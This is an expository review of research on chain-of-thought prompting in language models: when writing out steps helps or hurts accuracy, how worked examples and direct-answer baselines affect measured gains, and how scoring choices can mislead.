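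In terms of probabilities, suppose a model knows A and has to predict C, and that A affects C only through B. Then

P(C | A) = Σ P(C | B) P(B | A)

where the sum runs over the possible values of B. A model can learn both probabilities on the right from texts that mention A with B or B with C, even if no text mentions A with C.

Prystawski and colleagues proved that working through intermediate steps helps in a simple case, where the variables form a line and the training data contains only neighbouring pairs. Under their training objective, a direct estimate of how two distant variables are related is no better than a uniform guess, but an estimate that goes through the variables in between keeps part of the true relationship.

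They then tested the idea on artificial worlds of 100 yes-or-no variables, most of which depended directly on only a few others. For each world, they trained a small transformer on a million samples, each usually showing a cluster of related variables. They kept 25 strongly related pairs from appearing together in any sample, and after training asked the model to estimate one member of a pair from the other.

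The estimates were much more accurate when the model first generated values for other variables. The model did about as well when it chose these variables itself as when the experimenters supplied the ideal ones, but irrelevant variables did not help. Generating intermediate variables helped little when each training sample already contained nearly all the variables. It also helped little when the clusters did not match the real dependencies, because the model had not learned reliable links that it could combine.

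Direct estimates were almost perfect for related pairs that had appeared together in training. The network could therefore answer these correctly in one pass, which makes this explanation different from the one about layers. Written steps partly made up for missing training data. A model trained on samples that included the pairs needed over three times as much training before its direct estimates were as good as those made with written steps.

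Real text is far more complex than these worlds, and Prystawski and colleagues think their results apply mostly to prompts without worked examples. Their explanation fits questions that combine facts from different subjects better than it fits long arithmetic, where each operation is familiar and the difficulty is doing many of them in order.

### What do worked examples teach?

If a model learned how to reason from the examples in its prompt, bad reasoning in those examples should ruin its answers. Wang, Min and colleagues tested this on 800 GSM8K problems with an instruction-trained version of GPT-3 in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2022). In one of their examples, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and the problem asks how many are left after they eat 35. The correct solution is 32 + 42 − 35 = 39. The invalid version first calculates that the sister has 42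 − 32 = 10 more chocolates than Leah, then that 10 + 35 = 45, and finally that 45 − 6 = 39. The answer is right, but the steps don't justify it, and the 6 doesn't appear in the problem.

| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy on GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|
| Answers only | 15.4 |
| Valid steps | 48.5 |
| Invalid steps | 39.5 |
| Steps in scrambled order | 23.1 |
| Steps with numbers and wording unrelated to the question | 11.0 |

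When the steps in the examples were invalid, the model kept about 80% of its accuracy, or just under three quarters of its gain from seeing worked steps. When it answered correctly, its own reasoning was nearly always sound and did not imitate the faulty examples, so it must have learned to do such arithmetic before it saw the prompt. The relevance and order of the steps mattered much more than their validity, and examples with irrelevant steps worked worse than examples with no steps.

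So "format" has to mean more than a few lines of text before an answer. The examples show the model that it should start from the facts in the question and build each step on the previous ones. Valid steps still added nine points, so their content also matters. Wang and colleagues also found in preliminary tests that the original GPT-3, without instruction training, gained little from chain-of-thought examples, which again suggests that the prompt draws on what a model has already learned.

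Examples can make reasoning models, which write out steps without being asked, perform worse. *From Harm to Help* (2025) describes how a model often treats an example and a similarly worded question as the same problem, and copies the example's intermediate steps or even its conclusion. In other cases, the model fails to pick up a useful idea from the example.

Examples matter more when the task is new to the model and it has to work out the rule from them. Wang, Dong and Lei (2026), in *When does Chain-of-Thought Help*, analyse this case using a Markov chain, a sequence of states in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. An ordinary example shows only the first and last states, while a chain-of-thought example also shows every state in between. The analysis assumes the model simply counts which outcome follows each state most often.

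If every step uses the same rule, an example with ten steps shows that rule ten times. Under the analysis, this reduces the number of examples needed roughly in proportion to the number of steps. The reduction disappears if every step uses a different rule, because the example then shows each rule only once.

Noise also changes how much writing out steps helps. One rule in their experiments adds 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise subtracts 2. After one step, the likelier outcome leads by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. After two steps, the most likely total change is +2, with probability 0.64, followed by −1 with 0.32, so the lead shrinks to 0.32. The number of examples needed to identify the likeliest outcome rises with the inverse square of the lead. Other things being equal, a model needs about 3.5 times as many examples to identify the likeliest two-step result directly as to identify the likeliest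 single step. If the probability of adding 1 drops to 0.7, the leads are 0.4 for one step and 0.07 for two, and the ratio rises to about 33.

Wang, Dong and Lei confirmed the pattern with a language model on two-step tasks. In one, the model had to name a city from two rankings, such as the third-largest city in the second-largest state. Chain-of-thought examples helped more when both rankings used the same measure, either population or area, than when one used population and the other area. The noise in this analysis is randomness in the task, so the result does not mean that a model benefits from making mistakes in its own steps. The analysis also does not cover familiar problems that a model solves without examples.

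### Does the answer depend on the written steps?

A model could write a plausible chain of thought and still reach its answer independently of it. One way to check is to alter the finished chain and make the model answer at once. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that this matters to people who oversee a model by reading its chains, because if the model cannot do a task without writing, some of its working has to appear where they can see it, though perhaps not in a form they can understand.

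He and colleagues first made this check on tasks where theory predicts the result. Their small models, trained to write out the arrangement of five objects as it changed, scored 100%. When filler, random tokens or a template replaced the steps, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing. Further training that rewarded only correct final answers did not make the models less dependent on the steps. They then scored 71% to 80% with their own steps and under 2% without them.

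They then tested four open reasoning models on mathematics: three versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and Qwen3-32B. Replacing the chain with filler lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by 52 to 60 points. Qwen3-32B lost 82 points on the 2024 AIME and 69 on the 2025 AIME. The models still solved 13% to 33% of MATH-500 without their chains, and the largest model solved the most. For those problems, at least, a written chain is weaker evidence of how the model reached its answer.

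Cutting the chain short had a more gradual effect. With only the first 25%, 50% or 75% of its chain, Qwen3-32B solved 13%, 33% and 60% of the 2024 AIME problems. The part that was kept already stated the answer in 16%, 38% and 68% of cases. The model thus did little more than repeat an answer it had already written, and when the chain had not reached one, it could seldom finish the work in a single pass.

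Shuffling the sentences in the chain changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points. Shuffling the tokens lowered accuracy as much as removing the chain, even though 33% to 45% of the shuffled texts still contained the answer. The model may have needed to write the sentences in order, but once one of them states the answer, the model only has to find it. These tests show that the final answer depends on the chain, but they don't show which earlier steps were needed to produce that answer.

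The size of the losses is also hard to interpret. He and colleagues point out that earlier experiments of this kind, including work by Tamera Lanham and others in 2023, could not show whether accuracy fell because the reasoning was gone or because the model handled an altered chain poorly. On the rearrangement tasks, theory sets a limit that training cannot overcome. On MATH-500 and AIME the limit is unknown, and a model trained to answer directly might lose less than one that has always had a chain to read.

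## On which tasks do written steps help, and on which do they hurt?

If a chain of thought mainly lets a model carry out calculations that are too long for one pass through its layers, it should help with long calculations and do little elsewhere. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, found roughly this pattern both in other researchers' results and in their own. Later experiments found tasks on which writing out steps makes a model perform worse. This can happen because the task is hard to put into words, the steps introduce mistakes, or the model never gives its answer in a usable form.

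### What 110 papers reported

Sprague and colleagues started with 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences, one on machine learning and two on language processing. Of these, 516 mentioned chains of thought at least twice, and 110 compared a chain of thought with a direct answer from the same model on the same dataset, giving 1,218 comparisons. When a paper tried several prompts, they used the best chain-of-thought prompt and the best direct-answer prompt. They excluded methods that run the model several times, such as majority voting, because these use much more computation than a direct answer.

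Writing out a chain of thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as sorting words or tracking objects, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with a chain of thought and 56.1 without. Sprague and colleagues don't count this small difference as a success, because a fair comparison would give direct answers the same amount of computation, for example by combining the answers to several prompts.

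Many of the exceptions involved some calculation or logic. BIG-Bench Hard, the mixed benchmark that gained most, includes a navigation task that is essentially counting steps. One MMLU task on moral scenarios combines two questions in each item, so the model has to combine two answers. A few gains had no such explanation, including one on judging the quality of dialogues. Explaining exceptions after the fact can make a rule look more consistent than it is, which is a reason to give more weight to the experiments that Sprague and colleagues ran themselves.

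### The equals sign

The researchers tested 14 models on 20 datasets with greedy decoding, prompting each model either to answer immediately or to think step by step. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The results are averages over all the models. "Soft reasoning" covers questions that need more than a simple inference but have no agreed formal method, such as murder mysteries and law-school admission questions.

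| Kind of task | Direct answer (%) | Chain of thought (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | 74.8 | 75.7 | +0.9 |
| Soft reasoning | 58.3 | 60.3 | +2.0 |
| Knowledge | 73.3 | 77.5 | +4.2 |
| Symbolic | 45.2 | 56.1 | +10.9 |
| Mathematics | 22.6 | 50.2 | +27.6 |

The gain on mathematics would have been larger without GPQA, which Sprague and colleagues counted as mathematics. Every model scored between 18% and 29% on it with either prompt, about what guessing among four options would give. The average gain on the other three mathematical datasets was about 37 points. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, went from 18.5% to 85.4% on GSM8K.

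Much of the gain on knowledge questions came from MMLU and a harder version, MMLU-Pro, both of which include mathematics. Sprague and colleagues divided the questions by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's output. Questions with an equals sign accounted for as much as 95% of the total gain on MMLU, and a chain of thought made almost no difference on the rest. The equals sign is a crude marker of calculation, and it has limited use for deciding in advance whether to ask for steps because it may appear only after the model has started writing them.

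Chain of thought produced a statistically significant gain in 59 of the 182 model-dataset pairs outside mathematics and symbolic tasks, and 26 of those gains were on MMLU or MMLU-Pro. Ten of the 14 models also gained on StrategyQA, whose questions were designed to take several steps. Sprague and colleagues found no feature that predicts whether a chain of thought will help on non-mathematical questions in general.

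None of these models had built-in reasoning. Kurtulush's 2026 results fit the same pattern, but they came from models of much the same generation.

### Making a plan and carrying it out

A word problem can be solved by first turning it into a formal plan, such as a short program, and then carrying out the plan. In one GSM8K problem, Courtney says there were 48 people, and Kelly says that this overstates the number by 20%. The plan is to divide 48 by 1.2, and carrying it out gives 40.

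Sprague and colleagues tested which stage benefits from written steps by having models write a plan and then either answer directly from it, work through it step by step, or pass it to an outside solver. The solver was Python for arithmetic and Z3, an automated theorem prover, for logic.

For many models and datasets, writing a plan and then answering immediately produced less than half of the gain from written steps. Models did much better when they worked through the plan step by step, especially on mathematics. Giving the plan to an outside solver worked best in most cases, even though a plan the solver could not read counted as wrong, or as a random guess on multiple-choice questions. Sprague and colleagues call the chain of thought a "poor (but universal) approximation" to a solver.

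The result agrees with what Gao and colleagues found when they had Python run a model's programs, and extends their finding to logic. It holds for problems that a model can translate into a formal plan. On harder word problems, forming the plan may be the main obstacle, as Zhou and colleagues found with least-to-most prompting.

### Tasks that are hard to put into words

People are worse at recognising a face after describing it in words. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) used findings like this to look for tasks on which a chain of thought harms models' performance. They chose six kinds of task on which thinking in words makes people perform worse, and built larger versions of each to test models. They expected harm on three of them, where language itself seems to cause the problem. They were less sure about the other three, where the cause may be human limits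 such as a short working memory.

In the first task, an artificial grammar generates strings of letters. The model sees 15 valid strings and must judge whether a new string is valid. Each invalid string differs from a valid one by a single letter, and random guessing would score 50% on average. GPT-4o scored 87.5% when it answered directly and 64.4% with a chain of thought. Scores for six other models fell by between 2 and 9 points, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score changed little. A tree-of-thoughts prompt barely helped GPT-4o.

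The largest drop that Liu and colleagues report, 36.3 points, compares two different models. On a sample of 440 problems, GPT-4o scored 94.0% with direct answers, while o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, scored 57.7%. The researchers could not switch off o1-preview's reasoning, so they could not compare it with its own direct answers. GPT-4o's score fell 23.1 points when it wrote out steps, which is better evidence that the steps hurt because it compares the model with itself.

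In the second task, the model saw a person and then had to pick that person out of five photographs of people who all fit the same description. All six models did worse with a chain of thought, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 64.0% to 51.2%. Two of the six scored below the 20% expected from guessing, so their losses are weak evidence of harm.

The third task shows most clearly how written steps can mislead. The model learns labels for ten vehicles by guessing and getting feedback, over up to 15 passes through the list. One feature predicts the label for eight of the vehicles, but the other two are exceptions. Each vehicle also has a unique number plate, so the model can look up the label it saw last time. GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 passes with direct answers and 12.5 with a chain of thought, where it got stuck at about eight correct labels, as many as the general rule gets right. The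 disadvantage disappeared when the model was explicitly prompted to match number plates. It could therefore do the task with written steps, but its usual steps led it to look for a rule.

The other three tasks gave mixed results. On one dataset, GPT-4o's accuracy at spotting contradictions rose from 53.2% to 93.9% with a chain of thought, though the models that did best without one lost a few points. Models mostly got better at choosing the best of four flats, each described by 80 statements. People who deliberate over that many details lose track of them, but a model can reread them. Chain of thought made no significant difference on a puzzle about tilting cups of water.

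Liu and colleagues also checked whether their way of choosing tasks found more harm than a random choice would. They drew 100,000 random samples from comparisons that Sprague and colleagues had published, and none had as large an average loss as the tasks they had chosen. The parallel with people is therefore useful for finding tasks where written steps hurt, though it doesn't prove that models and people fail for the same reason. The tests used the leading models of 2024, and the losses may well be larger or smaller today.

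### Working out a rule from examples

In *The Curse of CoT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a similar loss when a model has to infer a rule from pairs of inputs and outputs. They tested 16 models on nine datasets, in which the rule might transform a grid of symbols, change a list of numbers or translate English into an invented language. Direct answers scored 5.1 points higher on average than step-by-step answers, roughly 30% against 25%. On the two datasets where the number of examples could vary, the gap grew as the prompt included more examples.

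The examples showed no reasoning, unlike those in an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt. One of the nine datasets was SCAN, which least-to-most prompting had almost solved with examples that spelled out the steps. A model can evidently follow a procedure in writing much more easily than it can discover one.

Zheng and colleagues first tested whether a chain of thought lowers accuracy simply because it separates the examples from the answer. They had models recite Shakespeare's sonnets or count down to one before answering, and accuracy generally fell as this filler grew longer. When they moved a real chain of thought before the examples, accuracy improved but stayed below that of direct answers. On two datasets, the filler lowered accuracy less than a real chain of thought did. Distance therefore explains part of the drop, but the content of the chain must also lower accuracy.

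A further test separated finding the rule from applying it. Models were worse at stating the rule than at applying the correct rule when it was given to them. On MiniSCAN, which uses an invented language, models did both correctly on only 5.3% of problems, yet 16.7% of their answers with a chain of thought were correct. Many correct answers must therefore have come after a wrong rule.

Zheng and colleagues explain this with two kinds of inference. In explicit inference, the model writes down a rule and applies it. In implicit inference, the network picks up the pattern without stating it, as it does when it answers directly. The rule written in a chain of thought is often wrong, and the added text weakens implicit inference by putting the examples farther from the answer. Among correct answers with a chain of thought, implicit inference alone had succeeded 7.5 times as often as explicit inference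 alone on one dataset and 3.6 times as often on another. They counted implicit inference as successful if the model also solved the problem when answering directly in a separate run. That is a reasonable stand-in, but it does not show what the network did while writing the chain.

Early reasoning models had the same problem. On three of the datasets, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 26.8%, o1-mini 18.7% and QwQ-32B 13.5%, while four ordinary models scored between 22.5% and 28.4% with direct answers. The reasoning models generated about 40 times as many tokens. Newer ones may do better, since reasoning models can propose a rule, check it and revise it, but we can't tell from these results.

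### Steps that introduce mistakes

Checking whether a word is a palindrome, the same forwards and backwards, doesn't require finding a hidden pattern. The rule is easy to state, so one might expect written steps to help. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Qwen3.6-27B, an open model whose built-in reasoning, or "thinking", can be switched on and off.

| Examples in the prompt | Thinking off (%) | Thinking on (%) |
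|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.9 | 95.5 |
| 1 | 89.9 | 81.9 |
| 4 | 95.2 | 88.6 |

With four examples in the prompt, thinking lowered the share of real palindromes the model recognised from 91% to 77%. The model rejected nearly all non-palindromes with or without thinking. A model receives tokens rather than letters, so it may have to spell a word out before it can compare the two ends, and it could get any letter wrong. Larni and colleagues suspect that the extra text interferes with a decision the model could already make, but they did not test either explanation. Thinking helped when the prompt had no examples, so the palindrome task alone cannot explain the loss. Another open model, Gemma4-31B, scored almost the same with and without thinking on this and three other easy character tasks.

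Extended thinking also had mixed effects on 2026 models in *BrainBench* (2026), a set of commonsense questions. It helped with social intent but hurt on some trick questions about wording and physics, where the model sometimes replaced a correct first answer with a wrong one after further reasoning.

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) examined theory-of-mind questions, which ask what somebody else believes or intends. Longer reasoning chains went with more wrong answers. Limiting chain length reduced the failures, which suggests that the pattern wasn't only due to harder questions leading to longer chains. The models also tended to start from the listed options and look for a way to justify one. They did better when they had to reason first and then match their conclusion to the options.

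Mistaken reasoning may also stop a model from using its tools. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes a model that directs searches and runs code. With thinking on, it sometimes did a calculation in text and got it wrong, when without thinking it had correctly run a program. In another case, it decided an online document was inaccessible before trying to search for it. These individual cases don't establish how often this happens.

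Researchers disagree about what causes such mistakes. One view is that every step carries a risk of error that depends on the step's difficulty, so the risk adds up over the chain. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) instead attributes the errors to the limited capacity of attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens.

### Answers lost to the output format

A low score with a chain of thought does not always mean bad reasoning. In tests by Liu and colleagues, a chain of thought lowered Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on the hardest set of flats from 42% to 6%, far below the 25% expected from guessing. The model often failed to return any answer after reasoning at length. Failing to answer is a problem for anyone using the model, but it does not show whether the steps were sound.

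Careful experimenters therefore check for it. Sprague and colleagues tailored their answer-extraction program to each dataset and model. Larni and colleagues found no unreadable replies in the palindrome test. Liu and colleagues worried that a chain of thought might make a model lose track of the order of the photographs, so they also asked about one pair of faces at a time, and the harm remained. Prompts for direct answers need the same care, because a badly chosen one can make written steps appear to help when they don't, as happened to Kojima and colleagues on StrategyQA.

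### When thinking changes the interpretation

"Some boys play" usually suggests that not all of them do, though it is literally true even if they all play. "Or" also often suggests "not both". *Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on what a speaker of such sentences believes, varying only how much reasoning each model could do before answering.

Thinking made 30 of 40 open reasoning models read "some", "or" or both more literally. For Qwen3-32B, the share of everyday readings fell by 51 points for "some" and 47 for "or". For GPT-5, it fell by 21 and 19 points when reasoning effort was raised from minimal to high. For DeepSeek-V4, the share rose for "some", and for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the direction of the change depended on the question format.

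Kou and colleagues also cut chains off partway and had the model answer at once. With no chain, Qwen3-8B gave the everyday reading of "some" 36% of the time. This rose to 52% after 128 tokens and fell to 1% by the end of the chain. The model seems to start from what a speaker would normally mean and then check what strictly follows from the words.

Neither reading is wrong in itself, so the shift towards literal readings is not simply a loss of ability. But someone who says that some of the tests failed rarely means that all of them may have failed. Thinking tended to help where the meaning depends on context. For example, someone who replies "I wore gloves" when asked about leaving fingerprints means no, and Qwen3-8B gained 17.5 points on one set of indirect replies. The shift towards literal readings is among the better-repeated findings on this subject. Other researchers had reported it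 for chain-of-thought prompts in 2024 and for Qwen3's thinking mode in 2026, and Kou and colleagues found it in newer Qwen models too.

Implicit social bias is a case where a change in the answers may be welcome. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) argued from the artificial-grammar result that if reasoning disrupts what a model has absorbed from statistical patterns, it should also weaken stereotypes absorbed in the same way. They tested 15 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. For example, a model labels words about careers and families with names such as "Ben" or "Julia". A score of 1 means that every label fits the stereotype, and 0 means no bias.

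Switching on thinking lowered Claude Opus 4.1's average score from 0.59 to 0.18. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 0.13 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.41, but these are different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of thinking. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 showed no significant change.

A second experiment counted against the original argument. Words such as "cause" and "restore" are neutral but tend to appear with negative or positive words ("cause damage", "restore peace"), and models learn to associate them with bad or good things. Thinking did not weaken these associations in any of the models. Apsel and Jones therefore suggest that reasoning brings out values that developers trained into some models, rather than reducing the influence of statistical patterns in general. They also warn that a model may score better on this test and still show the same bias in other ways.

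## How much do current models gain, and how should the gain be measured?

Telling a model to think step by step adds less than it did in 2022, partly because many models now write out steps without being told to. This also makes the gain harder to measure. If a model writes out steps when it is supposed to answer directly, its answer already gets some of the benefit, and the gain looks smaller than it is.

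### Higher averages, less consistency

*The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, Wharton School, 2025) tested eight models on the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond. Each model answered every question 25 times with the instruction "Think step by step" and 25 times with an instruction to answer directly, without explanation or thinking.

Among the five models without built-in reasoning, Gemini 2.0 Flash gained 13.5 points on average from writing out steps, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 11.7. The smallest gain, 4.4 points for GPT-4o-mini, could be due to chance. Answers with written steps took 5 to 15 seconds longer, an increase of 35% to 600%.

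Meincke and colleagues also counted the questions that a model got right all 25 times. By this measure, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 10.1 points, GPT-4o hardly changed, and the other three models got worse, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, which lost 17.2 points.

The average can rise while this share falls because written steps make a model's answers more varied. Suppose a model answering directly always gets four out of ten questions right and always gets the other six wrong, so it scores 40% on both measures. With written steps, it gets each of the six hard questions right in 10 of 25 tries and each of the four easy ones right in 24 of 25. Its average rises to 62%, but the share it always gets right falls to zero. The stricter measure is sensitive to even rare errors, since a model with a 98% chance of answering a question correctly has only a 60% chance of doing so 25 times in a row.

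The other three were early reasoning models. The instruction to think step by step raised o3-mini's score by 2.9 points and o4-mini's by 3.1, but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 3.3. It also added 10 to 20 seconds to each answer. These figures measure the effect of the prompt, not the value of reasoning, because the models can reason before answering whichever instruction they receive.

Newer models follow the same pattern. *ReasonLab* (Preet, Lin and Patel, 2026) compared prompts on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. For eight models run without built-in reasoning, a step-by-step prompt added 4.4 points on average. Four variations, including one that has the model plan first, added between 3.9 and 4.7. For four open reasoning models, none of these prompts changed the average by more than about half a point.

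Switching on built-in reasoning added 12.7 points for GPT-5.4 but only 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4. Preet and colleagues checked token counts to make sure both models had stopped reasoning when the setting was off. They left GPT-5 out of this comparison because it still reasoned on 18.2% of questions.

### Direct answers that contain reasoning

Token counts of this kind cover only a model's separate reasoning channel, but a model can also reason in its answer. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested six models with built-in reasoning switched off or set to its minimum, and had another model check the replies for steps of inference.

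| Type of question | Replies with reasoning, no further instruction (%) | Replies with reasoning, told to give only the answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5.2 | 0.1 |
| Multiple choice | 45.6 | 5.4 |
| Open-ended mathematics | 99.7 | 62.0 |

The Wharton comparison used multiple-choice questions and told models not to explain, so its direct answers probably contained little reasoning. Reasoning in direct answers is a much larger problem on benchmarks such as GSM8K, where the model has to produce a number.

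Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, measured how far this distorts the gain. In 16 of the 20 published comparisons they reviewed, nothing stopped the model from writing out its reasoning before a supposedly direct answer. They compared two ways of getting such an answer:

- For the requested baseline, they asked the model to give only its final answer, without any working.
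- For the forced baseline, they wrote the opening of the answer into the model's reply and let it add at most 16 tokens, which leaves almost no room to reason.

They tested 29 open models with up to 35 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families, with any built-in reasoning switched off. The questions came from GSM8K, MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard. Small changes in a prompt's wording or layout can change accuracy, so they averaged results over 24 prompt templates drawn at random for each benchmark. Some templates were drawn more than once, so each benchmark had 14 to 18 different ones.

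Even in the requested baseline, 43% of answers on each of the two mathematics benchmarks were longer than 16 tokens, as were 32% on BIG-Bench Hard. On GSM8K, this share ranged from 0% for some models to 100% for others. When asked only for the result of dividing 10 by 2/3, one model wrote 84 tokens, including its working.

A long answer does not always contain reasoning. A judge model found a reasoning step in 63% of the long answers on GSM8K and 68% on MATH-500, but in at most 1% of the short ones. Most of the other long answers only added text, such as a restatement of the question. Still, long answers were much more accurate than forced ones. On MATH-500, they were correct 38.0% of the time, compared with 17.7% for forced answers and 46.9% for chains of thought on the same questions.

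The wording of the request also affects how many answers are long. On GSM8K, all the answers were long when the prompt did not mention working, and a third were still long when it forbade showing any working under any circumstances. Accuracy in the forced baseline stayed between 22.8% and 25.1% whichever request came before it.

### Which model gains more?

Ariel and colleagues also tested Qwen4-Max, a commercial model from Alibaba, with its reasoning mode off. It was the most accurate of the 36 models they tried on the mathematics benchmarks. On 398 MATH-500 problems, it gained 2.7 points from a chain of thought against the requested baseline and 16.0 against the forced baseline. The first figure understates how much the model needs written steps because, judging by their length, 79% of its "direct" answers already included them.

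Because models differ in how often they do this, the choice of baseline can change which of two models appears to gain more. Suppose two models both score 30% when forced to answer directly. Model A never reasons unless prompted, so it also scores 30% in the requested baseline, and it reaches 70% with a chain of thought. Model B often reasons anyway, so it scores 70% in the requested baseline, and it reaches 90% with a chain of thought. Model A gains 40 points against either baseline, while Model B gains 60 against the forced baseline and only 20 against the requested one.

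Among the 29 models, changing the baseline reversed which model gained more in 18% of pairs on BIG-Bench Hard, 20% on GSM8K and 21% on MATH-500. Switching between two random templates with the same baseline reversed only 4% to 8% of pairs. Near-ties explain some of the reversals but not all. On MATH-500, 314 pairs had gains that differed by more than five points under both baselines, and 50 of these reversed.

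The choice of baseline may explain some of the disagreement about which models benefit. Wei and colleagues found that large models gained most, whereas Meincke and colleagues emphasised the benefit to models that do not reason by default. On MATH-500, a model's gain over the forced baseline rose by about 1.07 points for each extra point of direct-answer accuracy, but its gain over the requested baseline rose by only 0.03. Stronger models benefited more from written steps, but their answers under the requested baseline already included much of that benefit.

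### Correcting for unprompted reasoning

The two gains are linked by the share of requested answers that are long, which Ariel and colleagues call w. Let C be accuracy with a chain of thought, F accuracy in the forced baseline and R accuracy in the requested baseline. If long requested answers are as accurate as chains of thought, and short ones as accurate as forced answers, then

R = wC + (1 − w)F

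and therefore

C − R = (1 − w)(C − F).

For Qwen4-Max, w was 0.79 and the gain against the forced baseline was 16.0 points. The formula gives (1 − 0.79) × 16.0, or about 3.4 points, close to the measured gain of 2.7 points against the requested baseline. Anyone can calculate w from the lengths of the answers, without knowing which are correct.

This correction reduced the number of pairs in a different order from 84 to 24 (out of 406) on MATH-500, but only from 83 to 48 on GSM8K. Both assumptions are approximate, since many long answers contain no reasoning.

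The correction failed on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. The answers are often long names, so a long answer is weak evidence of reasoning, and only 20% of the long answers contained reasoning. The median gain from a chain of thought was also only 0.7 points, so small differences between the baselines could reverse the ranking of two models.

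Neither baseline isolates the effect of reasoning. The requested baseline allows an amount of reasoning that varies with the wording of the request, and the forced baseline can change a model's answers in other ways. In the requested baseline, for example, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B wrote long answers to only 4% of MATH-500 problems and scored 36.2%, but it scored 50.7% in the forced baseline. Starting the model's reply for it must have helped in some way other than giving it more room to reason.

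Starting the model's reply for it can also lower accuracy. When Lei and colleagues did this without a 16-token limit, the average accuracy of four models on open-ended mathematics fell from 83.8% to 32.8%. Some models reasoned inside the space for the answer or after it, and a few corrected their first answer, which was the only one that counted. Some of the loss may therefore come from an awkward format rather than from missing reasoning.

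The better baseline depends on the purpose. A company that will ask its model for short answers should measure the gain against the model's results when asked for short answers. The forced baseline is closer to what a researcher needs to measure how much a model depends on writing out its reasoning, provided that starting the model's reply for it doesn't itself make the answers worse.

### When worked examples get in the way

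Examples in a prompt can also change how much a model reasons. Ariel and colleagues put five GSM8K questions, with answers but no working, before a request for a direct answer. The share of long answers fell from 43.7% to 4.0%, and accuracy fell by 5.7 points. In the forced baseline, where models could not reason, the same examples raised accuracy by 2.9 points.

Examples with full working can lower accuracy too. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models on GSM8K. Mathstral-7B's developer trained it for step-by-step mathematics, while Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B are general-purpose models. All three can write out steps when given only the question.

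| Prompt | Mathstral (%) | Qwen2.5 (%) | Llama 3.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 83.8 | 88.6 | 67.3 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 86.1 | 90.9 | 81.4 |
| Eight examples written by people | 73.0 | 86.4 | 79.8 |
| Eight examples written by the model itself | 83.3 | 89.4 | 75.8 |

Examples written by people lowered Mathstral's score by almost 11 points but helped Llama, which often answered first and reasoned afterwards when it had only the question. Pushkin and colleagues think such examples distract a model that already reasons well, because it has to imitate an unfamiliar style as well as solve the problem. The last row supports this, since Mathstral lost almost nothing when the examples were in its own style. The evidence for Qwen is weaker. Pushkin and colleagues give its best score with human-written examples as 83.4%, but their results include 87.6% with four examples, only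 a point below its score with none.

These are small models from 2024, tested on one benchmark, and none is a reasoning model in the current sense. But DeepSeek reported in 2025 that examples also consistently worsened the performance of R1, its much larger reasoning model.

Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, found the opposite when they used far more examples. R1 and other reasoning models improved on mathematics as the number of worked examples rose, up to 128, while ordinary models often got worse. On geometry problems, Qwen3-14B scored 66.2% with 16 examples and 73.1% with 128. This is evidence against the idea that more examples always distract a reasoning model more, though it doesn't show that 128 examples are better than none. The order of the examples also mattered more as their number grew.

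One possible cause of interference is that a longer prompt makes a model reason less. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that models wrote up to 74% fewer reasoning tokens when other material surrounded the same problem, and did worse on olympiad-level mathematics. It did not test worked examples, though, and shorter chains are not always less accurate. Qwen3-14B wrote chains 24% shorter with 128 examples than with 16, and its accuracy rose.

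### What to ask about a claimed gain

To interpret a reported gain, a reader first needs to know how the researchers obtained the direct answers. Ariel and colleagues recommend that researchers describe this method and report each model's share of long answers.

The scoring method can matter just as much. Pushkin and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 one human-written example in the prompt and scored the same solutions in two ways. Accuracy was 3.0% when a program looked for the answer after a particular marker, and 86.9% when they asked the model to restate its final answer. With the first method, accuracy seemed to rise steadily as they added examples, but the model was mostly learning where to put its answer. Preet and colleagues found a similar problem with a prompt that has the model invent and solve practice questions first. Its score changed by more than 30 points depending on whether their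 program read the first or last answer in the reply.

The number of questions and trials determines how much of a gain could be luck. In *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models*, Salah and Muneer (2026) tested the reasoning model Grok-4.1 on 39 olympiad-level problems, taking one answer per problem for each combination of settings. The plain prompt beat the step-by-step prompt by 7.7 points at temperature 0.7 and lost by the same margin at temperature 1.0. They conclude that the best prompt depends on the temperature, but 7.7 points is only three problems. With 39 problems and a score near 55%, the standard error of a single score is about eight points, so chance could easily explain both results.

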